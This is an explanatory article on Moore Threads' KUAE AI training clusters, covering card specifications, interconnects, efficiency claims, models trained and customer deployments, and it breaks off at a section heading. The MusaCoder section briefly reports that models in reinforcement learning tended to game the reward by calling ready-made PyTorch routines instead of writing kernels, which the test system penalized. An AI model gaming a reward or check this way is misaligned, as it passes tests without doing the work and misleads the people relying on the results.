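# Moore Threads' KUAE AI training clusters

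## What a KUAE cluster is and how its cards are connected

Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors (GPUs), sells computing clusters for training and running large AI models under the name KUAE (夸娥). A cluster consists of many servers, each with several GPUs, connected by a fast network so that all the GPUs can work on one job. Chinese sources give the size of a cluster in cards, where a card is a single board with a GPU and its memory. The first KUAE clusters, in December 2023, had about 1,000 cards, and the large ones of 2025 and 2026 have about 10,000. Buyers get the servers, network, storage and management software as one package.

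Moore Threads (摩尔线程) was legally established on 11 June 2020, according to CITIC Securities' (中信证券) sponsorship letter for its stock market listing, *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025), though Caixin Global (2025) gives the date as October 2020. Its founder, Zhang Jianzhong, used to head Nvidia's business in China. The company owns no factories. According to its annual report, *2025年年度报告*, it designs chips and boards, pays other firms to make, package and assemble them, and buys servers and network equipment for its clusters. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since December 2025. Cloud products, which include data-centre cards, servers and clusters, brought in 1.46 billion of its 1.51 billion yuan in revenue in 2025, and the company lost about 1 billion yuan that year.

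### Why a model needs many cards

One card has too little memory to train a large model, and would be too slow even if the model fit. In a common training recipe, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient (the correction computed from the current batch of text) and 12 for data the training software keeps between steps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.12 TB. The MTT S5000, the card in the current KUAE clusters, has 80 GB of memory, so the model would fill fourteen cards and leave no room for processing text.

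Training time is the harder limit. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which for 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At its claimed peak of 1,000 TFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, one S5000 would take 200 years. Ten thousand of them would take about a week if no card ever waited for another. In practice they wait a great deal, depending on how much data they have to send each other.

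Engineers split the work in three main ways, usually all at once.

Data parallelism gives each group of cards a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After every step, the groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical. The exchange is large, but it happens once per step, and much of it can run while the cards are still computing.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across cards. Each card multiplies its own slice to get a partial result, and the cards must add these results together before any of them can continue. In the standard scheme, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

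Pipeline parallelism assigns each card a run of consecutive layers. A card sends the output of its last layer to the next card and later receives the matching gradients back. This moves little data between cards, but they sit idle at the start and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and drains.

A rough calculation shows how unequal the traffic is. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 2-byte numbers. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each layer then outputs 134 MB. Each copy of the model is split eight ways by tensor and eight ways by pipeline, so it occupies 64 cards, and it processes 32 sequences per step.

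| Way of splitting | What the cards exchange | How often | Data per card per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results of each layer | Four times per layer per sequence | 172 GB |
| Pipeline | Output of the last layer, and its gradients | Once each way per sequence | 8.6 GB |
| Data | Gradients of the card's own parameters | Once per step | 2.2 GB |

Tensor parallelism moves twenty times as much data as pipeline parallelism here, and the cards mostly have to wait for it. Engineers therefore keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest, and send the rest of the traffic over the slower network between servers. This combination of methods is usually called 3D parallelism. Moore Threads advertises a display of 3D parallelism on the clusters' product page, *MTT KUAE*, that helps operators find slow machines.

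### From card to server to cluster

KUAE has had two generations, KUAE1 and KUAE2, and the card is the main difference between them.

KUAE1 uses the MTT S4000, a card from December 2023 that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot, draws up to 450 watts and has 48 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware lists a 384-bit memory bus, which at 16 gigabits per second per line gives the 768 GB/s stated in Moore Threads' *MTT S4000*. Each server holds eight cards. Moore Threads' *MCCX D800 X1* describes the server as a chassis about 18 cm high with two Intel Xeon processors, 1 TB of system memory and a rated power of 6 kW.

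A cluster of 1,024 cards takes 128 of these eight-card servers, and one of 10,000 cards takes 1,250. At 6 kW each, the servers would have a total rated power of 768 kW in the smaller cluster and 7.5 MW in the larger one, not counting cooling or network switches.

KUAE2 uses the S5000. According to Moore Threads' *MTT S5000*, this card has a PH100 chip and is a flat module in an open industry format (OAM) instead of a slot-in board. Eight modules sit on a common base inside an SGX5000 server, which comes with air or liquid cooling. Each server still holds eight cards, so the server counts stay the same.

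| | KUAE1 | KUAE2 |
|---|---|---|
| Card | MTT S4000 | MTT S5000 |
| Eight-card server | MCCX D800 X1 | MTT SGX5000 |
| Memory per card | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 768 GB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Direct link between cards | up to 240 GB/s | about 800 GB/s |
| Claimed peak throughput | 100 TFLOPS in FP16 (disputed) | 1,000 TFLOPS, number format not named |

All of these are the company's own figures. The throughput row is easy to misread because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. Most training uses 16-bit formats (FP16 or BF16), and newer chips can do part of the work in 8 bits (FP8).

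Moore Threads' English specification for the S4000 now marks the number formats only as "Supported", without giving speeds. Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* reproduces company figures of 25 TFLOPS in FP32, 50 in TF32, 100 in FP16 and BF16, and 200 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023) gives the same figures except in the 16-bit formats, which it lists at 200 TFLOPS. The lower figure is very probably right, because it continues the doubling from one format to the next, whereas 200 would make the card no faster on 8-bit integers than on 16-bit numbers.

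It is also unclear which number format the S5000's peak speed refers to. Moore Threads' annual report gives "up to" 1,000 TFLOPS, dense, meaning that the figure excludes the extra speed some chips get by skipping zeros. The card supports formats from FP8 to FP64, and the maximum across them would normally be the FP8 rate. If so, the card's 16-bit peak is closer to 500 TFLOPS. The same uncertainty applies to the 10 exaflops that the company advertises for a 10,000-card cluster, which is the card figure times 10,000. That total is a theoretical peak, not the measured speed of a training run.

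Even on the cautious reading, 16-bit arithmetic became five times faster from the S4000 to the S5000, while the links between cards became a little over three times faster and the memory about twice as fast. An S5000 is therefore more likely than an S4000 to sit idle until data arrives, which makes the connections between cards more important.

A KUAE cluster also includes software. MUSA is Moore Threads' counterpart to CUDA, the platform on which programmers write code for Nvidia GPUs. The name covers both the common design of the chips and the software on top of it: the instruction set, programming model, drivers and libraries of ready-made mathematical routines. The important library for a cluster is MCCL, which carries out collective operations such as adding up gradients across all cards. A plug-in connects MUSA to PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models.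 Two KUAE programs form the layer above MUSA. KUAE Platform extends Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for distributing work over many servers, and handles user management, scheduling and monitoring. KUAE ModelStudio is used to develop and train models.

### MTLink inside the server, a network outside it

Data-centre engineers use "scale-up" to mean joining a small group of cards by very fast direct links, and "scale-out" to mean joining many such groups by a slower network that can grow to thousands of machines. KUAE uses a different technology for each.

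MTLink, the scale-up link, is Moore Threads' counterpart to Nvidia's NVLink. On the S4000, it is a bridge that connects two, four or eight cards at up to 240 GB/s. Cards in the D800 X1 can also exchange data directly over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. In the S5000 generation, MTLink connects the eight modules of a server, and its speed is about 800 GB/s, according to the company's annual report.

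Servers exchange data over a scale-out network. The D800 X1 has two network ports of 200 gigabits per second each, for either InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or Ethernet. Both can carry RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network adapter reads from or writes to another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor, which saves time on every transfer. Moore Threads names Nvidia's ConnectX-7 as the Ethernet adapter, so a first-generation KUAE server could still depend on Nvidia for its network even though it replaced Nvidia's GPUs.

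The server's two ports together carry 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. The eight cards share this bandwidth, so each gets 6.25 GB/s when all of them send at once. By comparison, Nvidia's DGX H100 server has a 400-gigabit port for each of its eight GPUs. Moore Threads advertises "premium" networking for the SGX5000 but gives no speed.

Moving 10 GB from one card to another shows what the difference means. Ignoring overheads, the transfer takes:

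- 12.5 milliseconds over the S5000's MTLink at 800 GB/s
- 42 milliseconds over the S4000's MTLink at 240 GB/s
- 200 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit network connection that the card has to itself
- 1.6 seconds over the D800 X1's network if all eight cards send 10 GB at the same time

The gap may be somewhat smaller than that, because chip makers often quote a link's speed as the sum of both directions, while network speeds cover only one. If the MTLink figures are sums, the two MTLink times double to 25 and 83 milliseconds. The S4000's link would still be about nineteen times faster than the shared network.

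A 10,000-card cluster of D800 X1 servers has 2,500 server ports to connect. No single switch has that many ports, so engineers arrange switches in layers, and data travelling between distant servers passes through several switches. Moore Threads' annual report lists three-tier, multi-rail, lossless networks among the technologies that the largest clusters need. In a multi-rail network, each server connects to several parallel networks, one for each card or pair of cards, so that matching cards in different servers can reach each other by a short route. In a lossless network, a congested switch signals senders to slow down instead of dropping their data.

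In the 10,000-card version of KUAE, MTLink connects the eight S4000 cards in each server, and a network joins the 1,250 servers into one cluster. Some press coverage has confused these two levels. When Moore Threads announced this version in July 2024, Tom's Hardware wrongly presented MTLink as the technology that scales to 10,000 GPUs, though the same article also correctly described it as connecting the eight cards in each server. TechPowerUp had already described it as an "intra-system interconnect". A December 2025 report by the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) can be misread in the same way. It describes MTLink in Huagang, the company's next chip architecture, as underlying support for clusters of more than 100,000 cards. Better scale-up links can help such a cluster by making its building blocks larger and faster, but a network still has to join the blocks.

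### The C256 supernode

A supernode is a larger building block, a group of dozens or hundreds of cards joined so tightly by scale-up links that they work almost as one machine. Moore Threads' version, the MTT C256, holds 128 cards in one standard-width cabinet and 256 in two cabinets side by side, according to ZeR0's report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, *国产GPU训出世界模型，登上国际榜单，首提三大AI工厂* (2026). A single layer of switches connects all the cards, so data pass through only one switch between any two. The company claims a delay of less than a microsecond, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026). Neither article identifies the card or gives the speed of its links.

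Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models stand to gain most. Many of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them, which saves arithmetic. But the experts sit on different cards, so in every such layer each card has to send its tokens to the cards with the right experts and then collect the results. Almost every card exchanges data with almost every other, and the pattern changes with each batch.

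Eight-card servers are poorly suited to this. If the experts are spread evenly over 64 cards, seven eighths of the tokens have to leave the server. If each card sends 1 GB of token data, the part that leaves the server takes 140 milliseconds over the D800 X1's shared network. The whole exchange would take about 4 milliseconds if the S4000's 240 GB/s link reached all 64 cards. Training software hides some of the delay by computing in the meantime, but a delay that much longer is hard to hide completely. A supernode of 256 cards would keep the entire exchange on the fast links.

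The cards are packed so densely partly because electrical signals in copper cable fade badly within three metres. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, a China Securities Journal report by 杨 (2026), attributes this point about copper to an engineer at the rival chip maker Biren. Optical links reach hundreds of metres, but some designs need extra signal-processing chips that use a lot of power.

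Packing cards densely makes power and failures harder to manage. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of Moore Threads, told 杨 that a supernode may draw 400 kW and that a high-density cabinet now reaches 48 kW, compared with 6 kW for a normal Chinese cabinet two or three years earlier. The C256 would have to go well past 48 kW, since 128 cards draw 58 kW even at the S4000's modest 450 watts each, before counting the processors and switches. Dong also said that a broken card used to matter little in an eight-card server, but in a supernode it can stop equipment worth more than 100 million yuan.

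Customers may not need 256 cards in one block. Peng Li, the chief technology officer of MetaX, said in Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026) that 64 cards were enough for many current models and that larger configurations could add needless cost. MetaX competes with Moore Threads and started with a 64-card cabinet, so Peng has an interest in saying this. Other firms are pursuing larger systems, and Huawei showed a 1,024-card supernode at the same conference. Even with supernodes, a 10,000-card cluster would still need an outer, scale-out network to connect about 40 C256 systems.

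Zhang outlined the C256 at Moore Threads' developer conference in December 2025, according to Jiemian's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*. In March 2026 Moore Threads, the China Mobile Research Institute and other partners published a reference design with the same layout of 128 cards in one cabinet and 256 in two. GMT8 Press' *Moore Threads and China Mobile Research Institute jointly release a 128-core high-density* (2026) describes this design but doesn't call it the C256. In April Moore Threads' annual report still called the C256 an "architecture plan". The July display was its first public showing, and neither ZeR0 nor TechNode mentions a delivery or a customer. The KUAE cluster that Moore Threads offers on its product page consists of eight-card SGX5000 servers.

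## How efficiently KUAE clusters train, and which models they have trained

A cluster's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast it trains a model, because cards sit idle waiting for data, machines fail, and after a failure the run has to repeat any work done since the last save. Moore Threads uses three measures to describe how large these losses are.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic a model needs with what the cards could do at full speed:

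MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of cards × peak speed of one card)

For an MoE model, the MFU calculation includes only the parameters that each token passes through. Cards often repeat some calculations to save memory, and MFU excludes this extra work. The same run can have an MFU of 60% against a card's 16-bit peak speed but only 30% against its 8-bit peak, because the peak speed is the denominator.

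Linear scaling efficiency compares a large cluster with a smaller one:

Linear scaling efficiency = (speed of large cluster ÷ speed of small cluster) ÷ (cards in large cluster ÷ cards in small cluster)

If 1,000 cards process 1 million tokens a second and 10,000 cards process 9.5 million, the scaling efficiency is 95%. Slow software can scale efficiently, because cards that compute slowly spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network.

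Effective training time covers breakdowns:

Effective training time = time in which the run makes lasting progress ÷ total elapsed time

### What Moore Threads has claimed

Moore Threads claims a scaling efficiency of 91% for a first-generation KUAE cluster with a thousand S4000 cards, and mentions cluster sizes from 64 to 1,024 cards. If the baseline was 64 cards, a cluster with 16 times as many cards would have trained about 14.6 times as fast.

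The thousand-card cluster had reached 50% utilization by July 2024, according to *Moore Threads Upgrades KUAE Intelligent Computing Center to Support AI Power* (Sun, 2024). The company was aiming for 60% utilization and over 99% stability with 10,000 cards. Sun doesn't define utilization, but it is very probably model FLOPs utilization (MFU), since the company later reported an MFU of exactly 60%.

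Moore Threads first gave results for a 10,000-card cluster at its developer conference in December 2025, as Huanqiu (环球网) reported. It repeated them in its annual report in April 2026, this time specifying that the cards were S5000s, and again in Shanghai in July.

| Date | Cluster | Utilization | Scaling efficiency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | About 1,000 S4000 cards | – | 91% | – |
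| July 2024 | About 1,000 S4000 cards | 50% | – | – |
| July 2024 (target) | 10,000 cards | 60% | – | Over 99% "stability" |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 10,000 S5000 cards | 60% dense, 40% MoE | 95% | Over 90% effective training time |

On its S5000 page, Moore Threads identifies the models behind the two MFU figures as Llama3-70B, a dense model with the architecture of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and "DeepSeek-236B", an MoE model. MoE models normally have a lower MFU because the cards training them have to exchange much more data.

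According to the same page, the 95% applies to scaling from thousands of cards to tens of thousands. The starting point was therefore probably at least 1,000 cards, and a cluster of that size already has many of the network delays that a 64-card cluster avoids. So 95% on the S5000 isn't clearly an improvement on 91% on the S4000.

Moore Threads has not published efficiency figures for anything larger. On 6 December 2026 it announced that a customer had installed and switched on 20,000 S5000 cards in one cluster (张, 2026, *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练*). The customer will use them mainly to train large models, but there are no results yet.

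The 99% target and the 90% result in the table's last column may not be comparable, because "stability" in 2024 could have meant either hardware availability or effective training time. Suppose a failure interrupts a run every five hours. The machines are down for 3 minutes, the software needs 10 minutes to restart and load the last saved copy of the model, and the cards take another 15 minutes to repeat lost work. The hardware is available 99% of the time, but effective training time is only about 91%. The later figure is therefore compatible with the target if Moore Threads meant availability. If it meant effective training time, the cluster may have missed the target by a wide margin, since "over 90%" would be an odd way to describe 99%.

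### Checking the numbers

Moore Threads' training claims offer a clue to which number format the S5000's 1,000 TFLOPS, and therefore the cluster's 10 exaflops, is based on. If 60% MFU meant 60% of 1,000 TFLOPS, each card would sustain 600 TFLOPS. Meta got about 400 TFLOPS from each Nvidia H100 when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of them. The S5000 would then be about 50% faster than the H100, and Moore Threads would surely advertise that. Instead it claims "over 74%" of the training performance of leading foreign products. Its footnotes list three unnamed products for comparison, and the fastest has the H100's specifications.

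60% of a 16-bit peak of 500 TFLOPS is 300 TFLOPS per card, three quarters of what Meta achieved, which fits the 74% claim well. The 1,000 TFLOPS is therefore very likely the 8-bit (FP8) peak, and a 10,000-card cluster has a 16-bit peak of about 5 exaflops.

Even so, 60% is high, since Meta's 400 TFLOPS was only about 40% of the H100's peak. Some of the difference may be real, because a slower card is easier to keep supplied with data, but some may come from how the percentage was calculated. Moore Threads claims that FP8 speeds up training on the S5000 by more than 30%. If the engineers ran Llama3-70B partly in FP8 but divided the measured speed by the 16-bit peak, the same software would reach only about 46% in pure 16-bit training. The company hasn't said which format the run used.

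When Moore Threads announced a 10,000-card cluster in July 2024, it also promised 10 exaflops, although Sun's English report mentions only "petaFLOPS-level" computing power, which ten S4000 cards would reach. At 100 TFLOPS per card in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 S4000s would supply only 1 exaflop, or 2 if TechPowerUp's doubtful figure of 200 TFLOPS is correct. The company exhibited the S4000 alongside the 10,000-card design that month, according to the Chinese semiconductor news site Laoyaoba, but it probably based the total on its next card, the S5000, since 10,000 of those would supply exactly 10 exaflops.

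A third claim dates from the launch in December 2023. A cluster of 1,000 S4000s could train Aquila2, a model with 70 billion parameters, in 33 days and a model with 130 billion in 56 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*. The article gives no number of tokens, and without one the claim means little. Assuming 200 billion tokens, the calculation for the smaller model goes as follows:

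- The training needs 6 × 70 billion × 200 billion = 8.4 × 10²² operations.
- A thousand cards running for 33 days provide 2.85 billion card-seconds.
- Each card therefore has to sustain about 29 TFLOPS, or 29% of its likely 16-bit peak.

That is a believable speed for new hardware. The larger model would need 32 TFLOPS per card for the same number of tokens, so the two claims are at least consistent with each other. But 200 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size. At the 50% utilization of July 2024, the cluster could process about 340 billion tokens in 33 days. It would need four years to process 15 trillion, the amount in the previous section's example. The 33-day figure is probably for a short demonstration run or a planning estimate.

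Huanqiu attributes the 60% MFU figure to the 10,000-card cluster. MFU measured on all 10,000 cards already reflects network delays, because they lower the tokens per second used to calculate it. People sometimes multiply all the efficiency figures together to estimate a cluster's real speed, but multiplying 60% by the 95% scaling efficiency would count those delays twice. It would be correct only if the 60% had been measured on a smaller cluster.

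Engineers usually measure MFU while a run is going well, so it doesn't include the time lost to failures, which effective training time does account for. An MFU of 60% and an effective training time of 90% give 54% of peak performance over the whole run. At that rate, 10,000 S5000s would need about 27 days to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

### Models trained on the clusters

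An efficiency figure can come from a test of a few hours. A finished model is better evidence that a cluster works, because the cluster had to keep running until training ended. The evidence is much stronger if the cluster pretrained the model, starting from random values and using trillions of tokens, than if it only trained an existing model further, which usually takes far less computing.

| Model | Cards | Duration | Data | Type of training |
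|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-infini-3B (2024) | About 1,000 S4000 | 13.2 days | Not given | Probably pretraining |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | About 1,000 S5000 | Not given | Not given | "Full-process", starting point not given |
| EvoPhys-World | S5000, number not given | Not given | Not given | "Native" training, starting point not given |
| MusaCoder (2026) | 512 S5000 | Not given | Programming tasks | Further training |
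| MoE-236B | About 10,000, type not given | Not given | Over 25 trillion tokens | Pretraining |

MT-infini-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained for 13.2 days without a fault, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-made Moore Threads AI GPUs used for three billion parameter LLM training*. If all 1,000 cards sustained 30 to 50 TFLOPS each, they could have processed 2 to 3 trillion tokens in that time, which is plenty for pretraining a model this small.

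The Chinese site cnBeta published a table that ranked the run third in speed, ahead of several Nvidia clusters of the same size. Tom's Hardware advised treating the comparison with great caution because the table didn't name the Nvidia GPUs and those clusters had trained different models. The run also wasn't a hard test of the connections between cards, because there was little need to split the model's layers across many of them. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 48 GB, so two S4000s could hold a full copy.

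The 13.2-day run is more interesting as a test of reliability. If 1,000 cards fail about once every 13 days, 10,000 cards with the same failure rate per card will fail about every 32 hours. One fault-free run can't establish the rate, but this calculation shows why reliability is much harder to achieve with 10,000 cards.

ZeR0 reported in July 2026 that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, had trained RoboBrain 2.5, a model designed to control robots, on a thousand-card S5000 cluster. BAAI used FlagOS-Robo, a version of FlagOS, its software for running the same training code on different makers' chips. BAAI had published tests of FlagOS on three models and six AI chips, including the S5000, in March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026). BAAI's involvement makes it more credible that the S5000 can run training software written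 outside Moore Threads, but neither article gives a training speed.

According to ZeR0, a team at Peking University trained EvoPhys-World entirely on a KUAE cluster of S5000s. EvoPhys-World is a world model, meant to generate scenes that change over time as the physical world would. Moore Threads promotes it as the first "5D" world model. ZeR0 wrote that the model had held first place for 37 days in the world-generation category of WorldScore, a benchmark from Stanford. Unlike most claims about KUAE, this one rests on a test that Moore Threads doesn't control. The ranking is evidence of the model's quality, but a slow cluster can also produce a good model. Without the number of cards, the training time and the model's size, nobody can work out how efficient the training was.

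Moore Threads also reports that Wan2.1, an open video model, trained stably on a thousand cards. The only efficiency figure for Wan2.1, an MFU of 51%, comes from a test with 16 cards in two servers.

#### MusaCoder

In the best-documented case, Cheng, Lu and colleagues at Moore Threads further trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU (*MusaCoder*, 2026). Moore Threads needs such kernels for its own chips because most existing ones are for Nvidia's. The team used 64 servers with eight S5000 cards each.

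In the first of three training stages, the models learned from worked examples of writing and repairing kernels. The researchers had to add many examples of basic operations because early versions got almost every convolution wrong. In the second stage, the models wrote many kernels themselves, a testing system discarded those that failed, and the models trained on the rest. The researchers kept a variety of correct solutions instead of only the fastest, so that the models would keep trying different approaches.

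The third stage was reinforcement learning. The testing system, MooreEval, compiled and ran each new kernel, then rewarded it first for correctness and then for speed. It also penalized a common form of cheating, calling a ready-made PyTorch routine instead of writing the kernel. When every attempt at a hard task failed, the system gave the model the error messages and prompted it to fix the kernel, because a model learns very little from a set of equally bad attempts.

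The models were tested on KernelBench, in which a model has to turn PyTorch programs into correct, fast GPU code, and on a version of it for MUSA. The 27-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two much larger general models.

ZeR0 calls MusaCoder the first open-source code model with "full-chain" training on Chinese GPUs, but that refers to the stages after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also puts a different load on a cluster than pretraining, where all the cards work on the same step and one slow card can hold up the rest. In MusaCoder, some cards wrote kernels while others tested them or updated the model. These jobs ran partly out of step, so MusaCoder had to filter out attempts from versions of the model that were too old. MusaCoder shows that 512 S5000s can handle a complicated training job, but this has little bearing on the 60% MFU or the 95% scaling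 efficiency.

#### The 236-billion-parameter model

MoE-236B matters most for the claims about large clusters, because its pretraining run is the only one reported on about 10,000 cards. Moore Threads presented the model in July 2026. According to ZeR0, a cluster that the company built with partners trained it from scratch on more than 25 trillion tokens, with an effective training time of over 90%. TechNode gave the same parameter and token counts. Neither article names the partners or the model's owner, and neither mentions a paper or published weights, which would let outsiders run the model. *摩尔线程首度公开多项训推成果 布局三座“AI工厂”* in 证券时报 adds only that the clusters can resume training from a saved copy after a failure.

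The amount of training is plausible. The model is the same size as the "DeepSeek-236B" on the S5000 page, which suggests that it uses the architecture of DeepSeek-V2, an open model that uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. With that architecture, training on 25 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand S5000s at 40% of a 500-TFLOPS peak would need 18 days, or 20 with an effective training time of 90%. A cluster that size could have finished the training between the end of 2025 and July 2026, even at half the claimed speed.

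Moore Threads has also published a comparison of training loss for a DeepSeek-236B run, possibly the same one. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If a chip makes small arithmetic errors, the loss gradually departs from that of a correct run. Over the first 30,000 steps, the loss on the company's 10,000-card cluster stayed within 0.6% of the loss on a cluster of foreign GPUs.

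That is reassuring about the early part of the run. DeepSeek processed up to 38 million tokens per step when it trained DeepSeek-V2. At that rate, 30,000 steps cover about 1.1 trillion tokens, less than 5% of 25 trillion, and numerical problems can appear much later. Moore Threads also claims that its model scored higher on later tests than the foreign cluster's model after both had trained on the same amount of data. The higher score probably reflects chance or some difference in the settings, since a correct chip should produce an equally good model.

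If the owner published the weights, other researchers could test the model's quality. To check the training speed, they would need the training logs, including the number of cards, the tokens per second and every interruption.

### The training software

Much of a cluster's efficiency depends on software, and Moore Threads released two large pieces of it in late 2026. On 28 October it published the code of Megatron-MUSA-Titan, a framework for training mixture-of-experts (MoE) models with trillions of parameters on about 10,000 cards. DoNews' *摩尔线程开源万卡级MoE训练框架Megatron-MUSA-Titan*, an automatically generated news summary, lists several features aimed at the weak points of MoE training, including DeepEP, a communication library for sending tokens to the right experts, and an engine that moves data between cards while they compute. The framework also supports FP8 training in which each small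 block of numbers has its own scale, so that one extreme value doesn't reduce the precision of all the others.

KUAE Training Suite v2.2.0 followed in November. It combines common training frameworks, Moore Threads' basic AI software and supporting tools, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程发布KUAE Training Suite v2.2.0* (2026). The suite covers pretraining and post-training, and the company says it can support trillion-parameter models on 10,000 cards. An earlier version was already in use for MoE-236B. Moore Threads hasn't said how much faster or more reliable the new version is.

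Moore Threads claimed in July that its optimizations had nearly doubled the pretraining speed of Kimi K2, an open MoE model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It gave no starting speed, so the doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40% MFU or from 10% to 20%. The code of Megatron-MUSA-Titan is public, so a customer with enough S5000s could now measure the speed independently.

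## Who has ordered KUAE clusters and which ones are running

Chinese announcements use the term "10,000-card cluster" (万卡集群) loosely. It can refer to any of five stages, and a project may stop at any of them:

- A design that supports the size. Moore Threads intends its Huagang chips for clusters of more than 100,000 cards, but it hasn't built one.
- An agreement to build a cluster. JD Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the retailer JD.com, plans one with 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026).
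- Delivered cards. The buyer has them but may not have installed them. The S5000 "deployments" in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou in Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) have got at least this far.
- A powered-on cluster. The cards are in their racks and start up, which Chinese engineers call 点亮 ("lighting up"), but they may not have run any real work. A customer recently reached this stage with 20,000 cards, according to 快科技's *摩尔线程：20000卡全功能GPU产品已完成交付并集群点亮* (2026).
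- A cluster in service, on which people train or run models. Moore Threads' annual report describes a 10,000-card S5000 cluster this way.

The table gives the furthest stage that the evidence supports for each project.

| Date | Customer | Card | Size | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | None named, apparently Moore Threads' own | S4000 | About 1,000 | In service by July 2024 | Sun |
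| July 2024 | China Mobile Qinghai, China Unicom Qinghai, Beijing Dedaoxin, China Energy Engineering, Guilin Huajue | Not given | Three clusters of 10,000 | Agreement | Sun |
| 2025 | Not named | S5000 | About 10,000 | In service | Moore Threads |
| December 2025 | None | Future Huagang cards | Over 100,000 | Design | Moore Threads |
| August 2026 | Not named (Beijing, Wuxi, Hangzhou and other cities) | S5000 | Not given | Delivered, possibly in service | Global Times |
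| September 2026 | JD Cloud | Not given | 100,000 | Agreement | Global Times |
| December 2026 | Not named | S5000 | 20,000 | Powered on | 快科技 |

The named customers in the table all have only agreements. The delivered clusters have either an unnamed customer or no customer, so outsiders can't ask a buyer whether a large cluster works.

### The first centre and the three projects of 2024

Moore Threads launched KUAE in December 2023 together with a thousand-card computing centre. Sun treats the centre as the company's own and mentions no buyer. The centre was clearly running by July 2024, when Moore Threads reported its utilization. The 3-billion-parameter model MT-infini-3B was probably trained there, since its training used the same type of card and about as many of them.

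The three 10,000-card projects of July 2024 are much harder to trace. Two of the five partners are provincial branches of state telecom operators, and China Energy Engineering is a state construction group. Sun doesn't match the partners to the projects or give any completion dates.

None of the five appears as a KUAE buyer in the company's review of its 2025 business. The annual report names China Mobile as a customer, but for cloud desktops in several provinces. Those desktops use a different card, the S3000. The S5000 cluster now in service could be one of the three projects under another name, but nothing connects it to any of the partners.

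The accounts rule out large deliveries in 2024, when all cloud products together brought in about 417 million yuan. If Moore Threads had delivered all 30,000 cards that year, it would have earned less than 14,000 yuan for each, even if it had sold no other cloud products.

The partners had good reason to wait. Zhang, the company's founder, told Sun that a computing centre takes around five years to earn back its cost. A buyer of 10,000 S4000s in 2024 would have competed for most of that period with owners of the much faster S5000. Moore Threads hasn't said whether the partners waited for the new card, changed the projects or let them lapse.

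### The S5000 clusters

There is better evidence that a large S5000 cluster is in service. According to its annual report, Moore Threads finished deploying the cluster and put it into use in 2025. The 236-billion-parameter model that Moore Threads presented in July 2026 is further evidence, if the company's account of the model's training is accurate.

Its owner is unknown, but the annual report contains a clue. The five largest customers of 2025 spent 1,375 million yuan in total. The report lists amounts for the second, fourth and fifth, which leaves 654 million for the first and third together. Since the third must have spent no less than the fourth and no more than the second, the largest customer spent between 397 and 463 million yuan, or 26% to 31% of the company's revenue.

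If that customer bought all 10,000 cards in 2025, it paid at most 46,000 yuan per card, including any servers and networking. That would be less than half the price of Nvidia's H20, a weakened card for the Chinese market, which cost around 100,000 yuan in 2024.

More probably, the cluster had several buyers or Moore Threads kept part of it. The company has said that it worked with partners to build the cluster for the 236-billion-parameter model, which would fit shared ownership if this is the same cluster. Its own fixed assets also rose from 125 to 431 million yuan in 2025, mainly because of test equipment for a new machine room. The cluster may also have fewer than 10,000 cards, since the company's term, 万卡级, means "10,000-card class" and isn't an exact count.

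The three cities named in August 2026 are equally hard to interpret, because Global Times gives no sizes, operators or opening dates for the installations. Moore Threads has its headquarters in Beijing and subsidiaries in Wuxi and Hangzhou, so some of the installations could be its own. They could also belong to local customers, since a company has good reason to open an office near a large buyer.

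Global Times also reported that the "first batch" of clusters had passed national security and reliability evaluations. This probably refers to 安全可靠测评, a Chinese government programme that assesses whether products are safe and dependable enough for public bodies to buy. "First batch" could mean the first clusters Moore Threads built, or that its clusters were among the first products of their kind to pass. Passing could lead to government orders, but the evaluation doesn't measure training speed, and a product can pass without a customer using it.

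### JD Cloud's 100,000 GPUs

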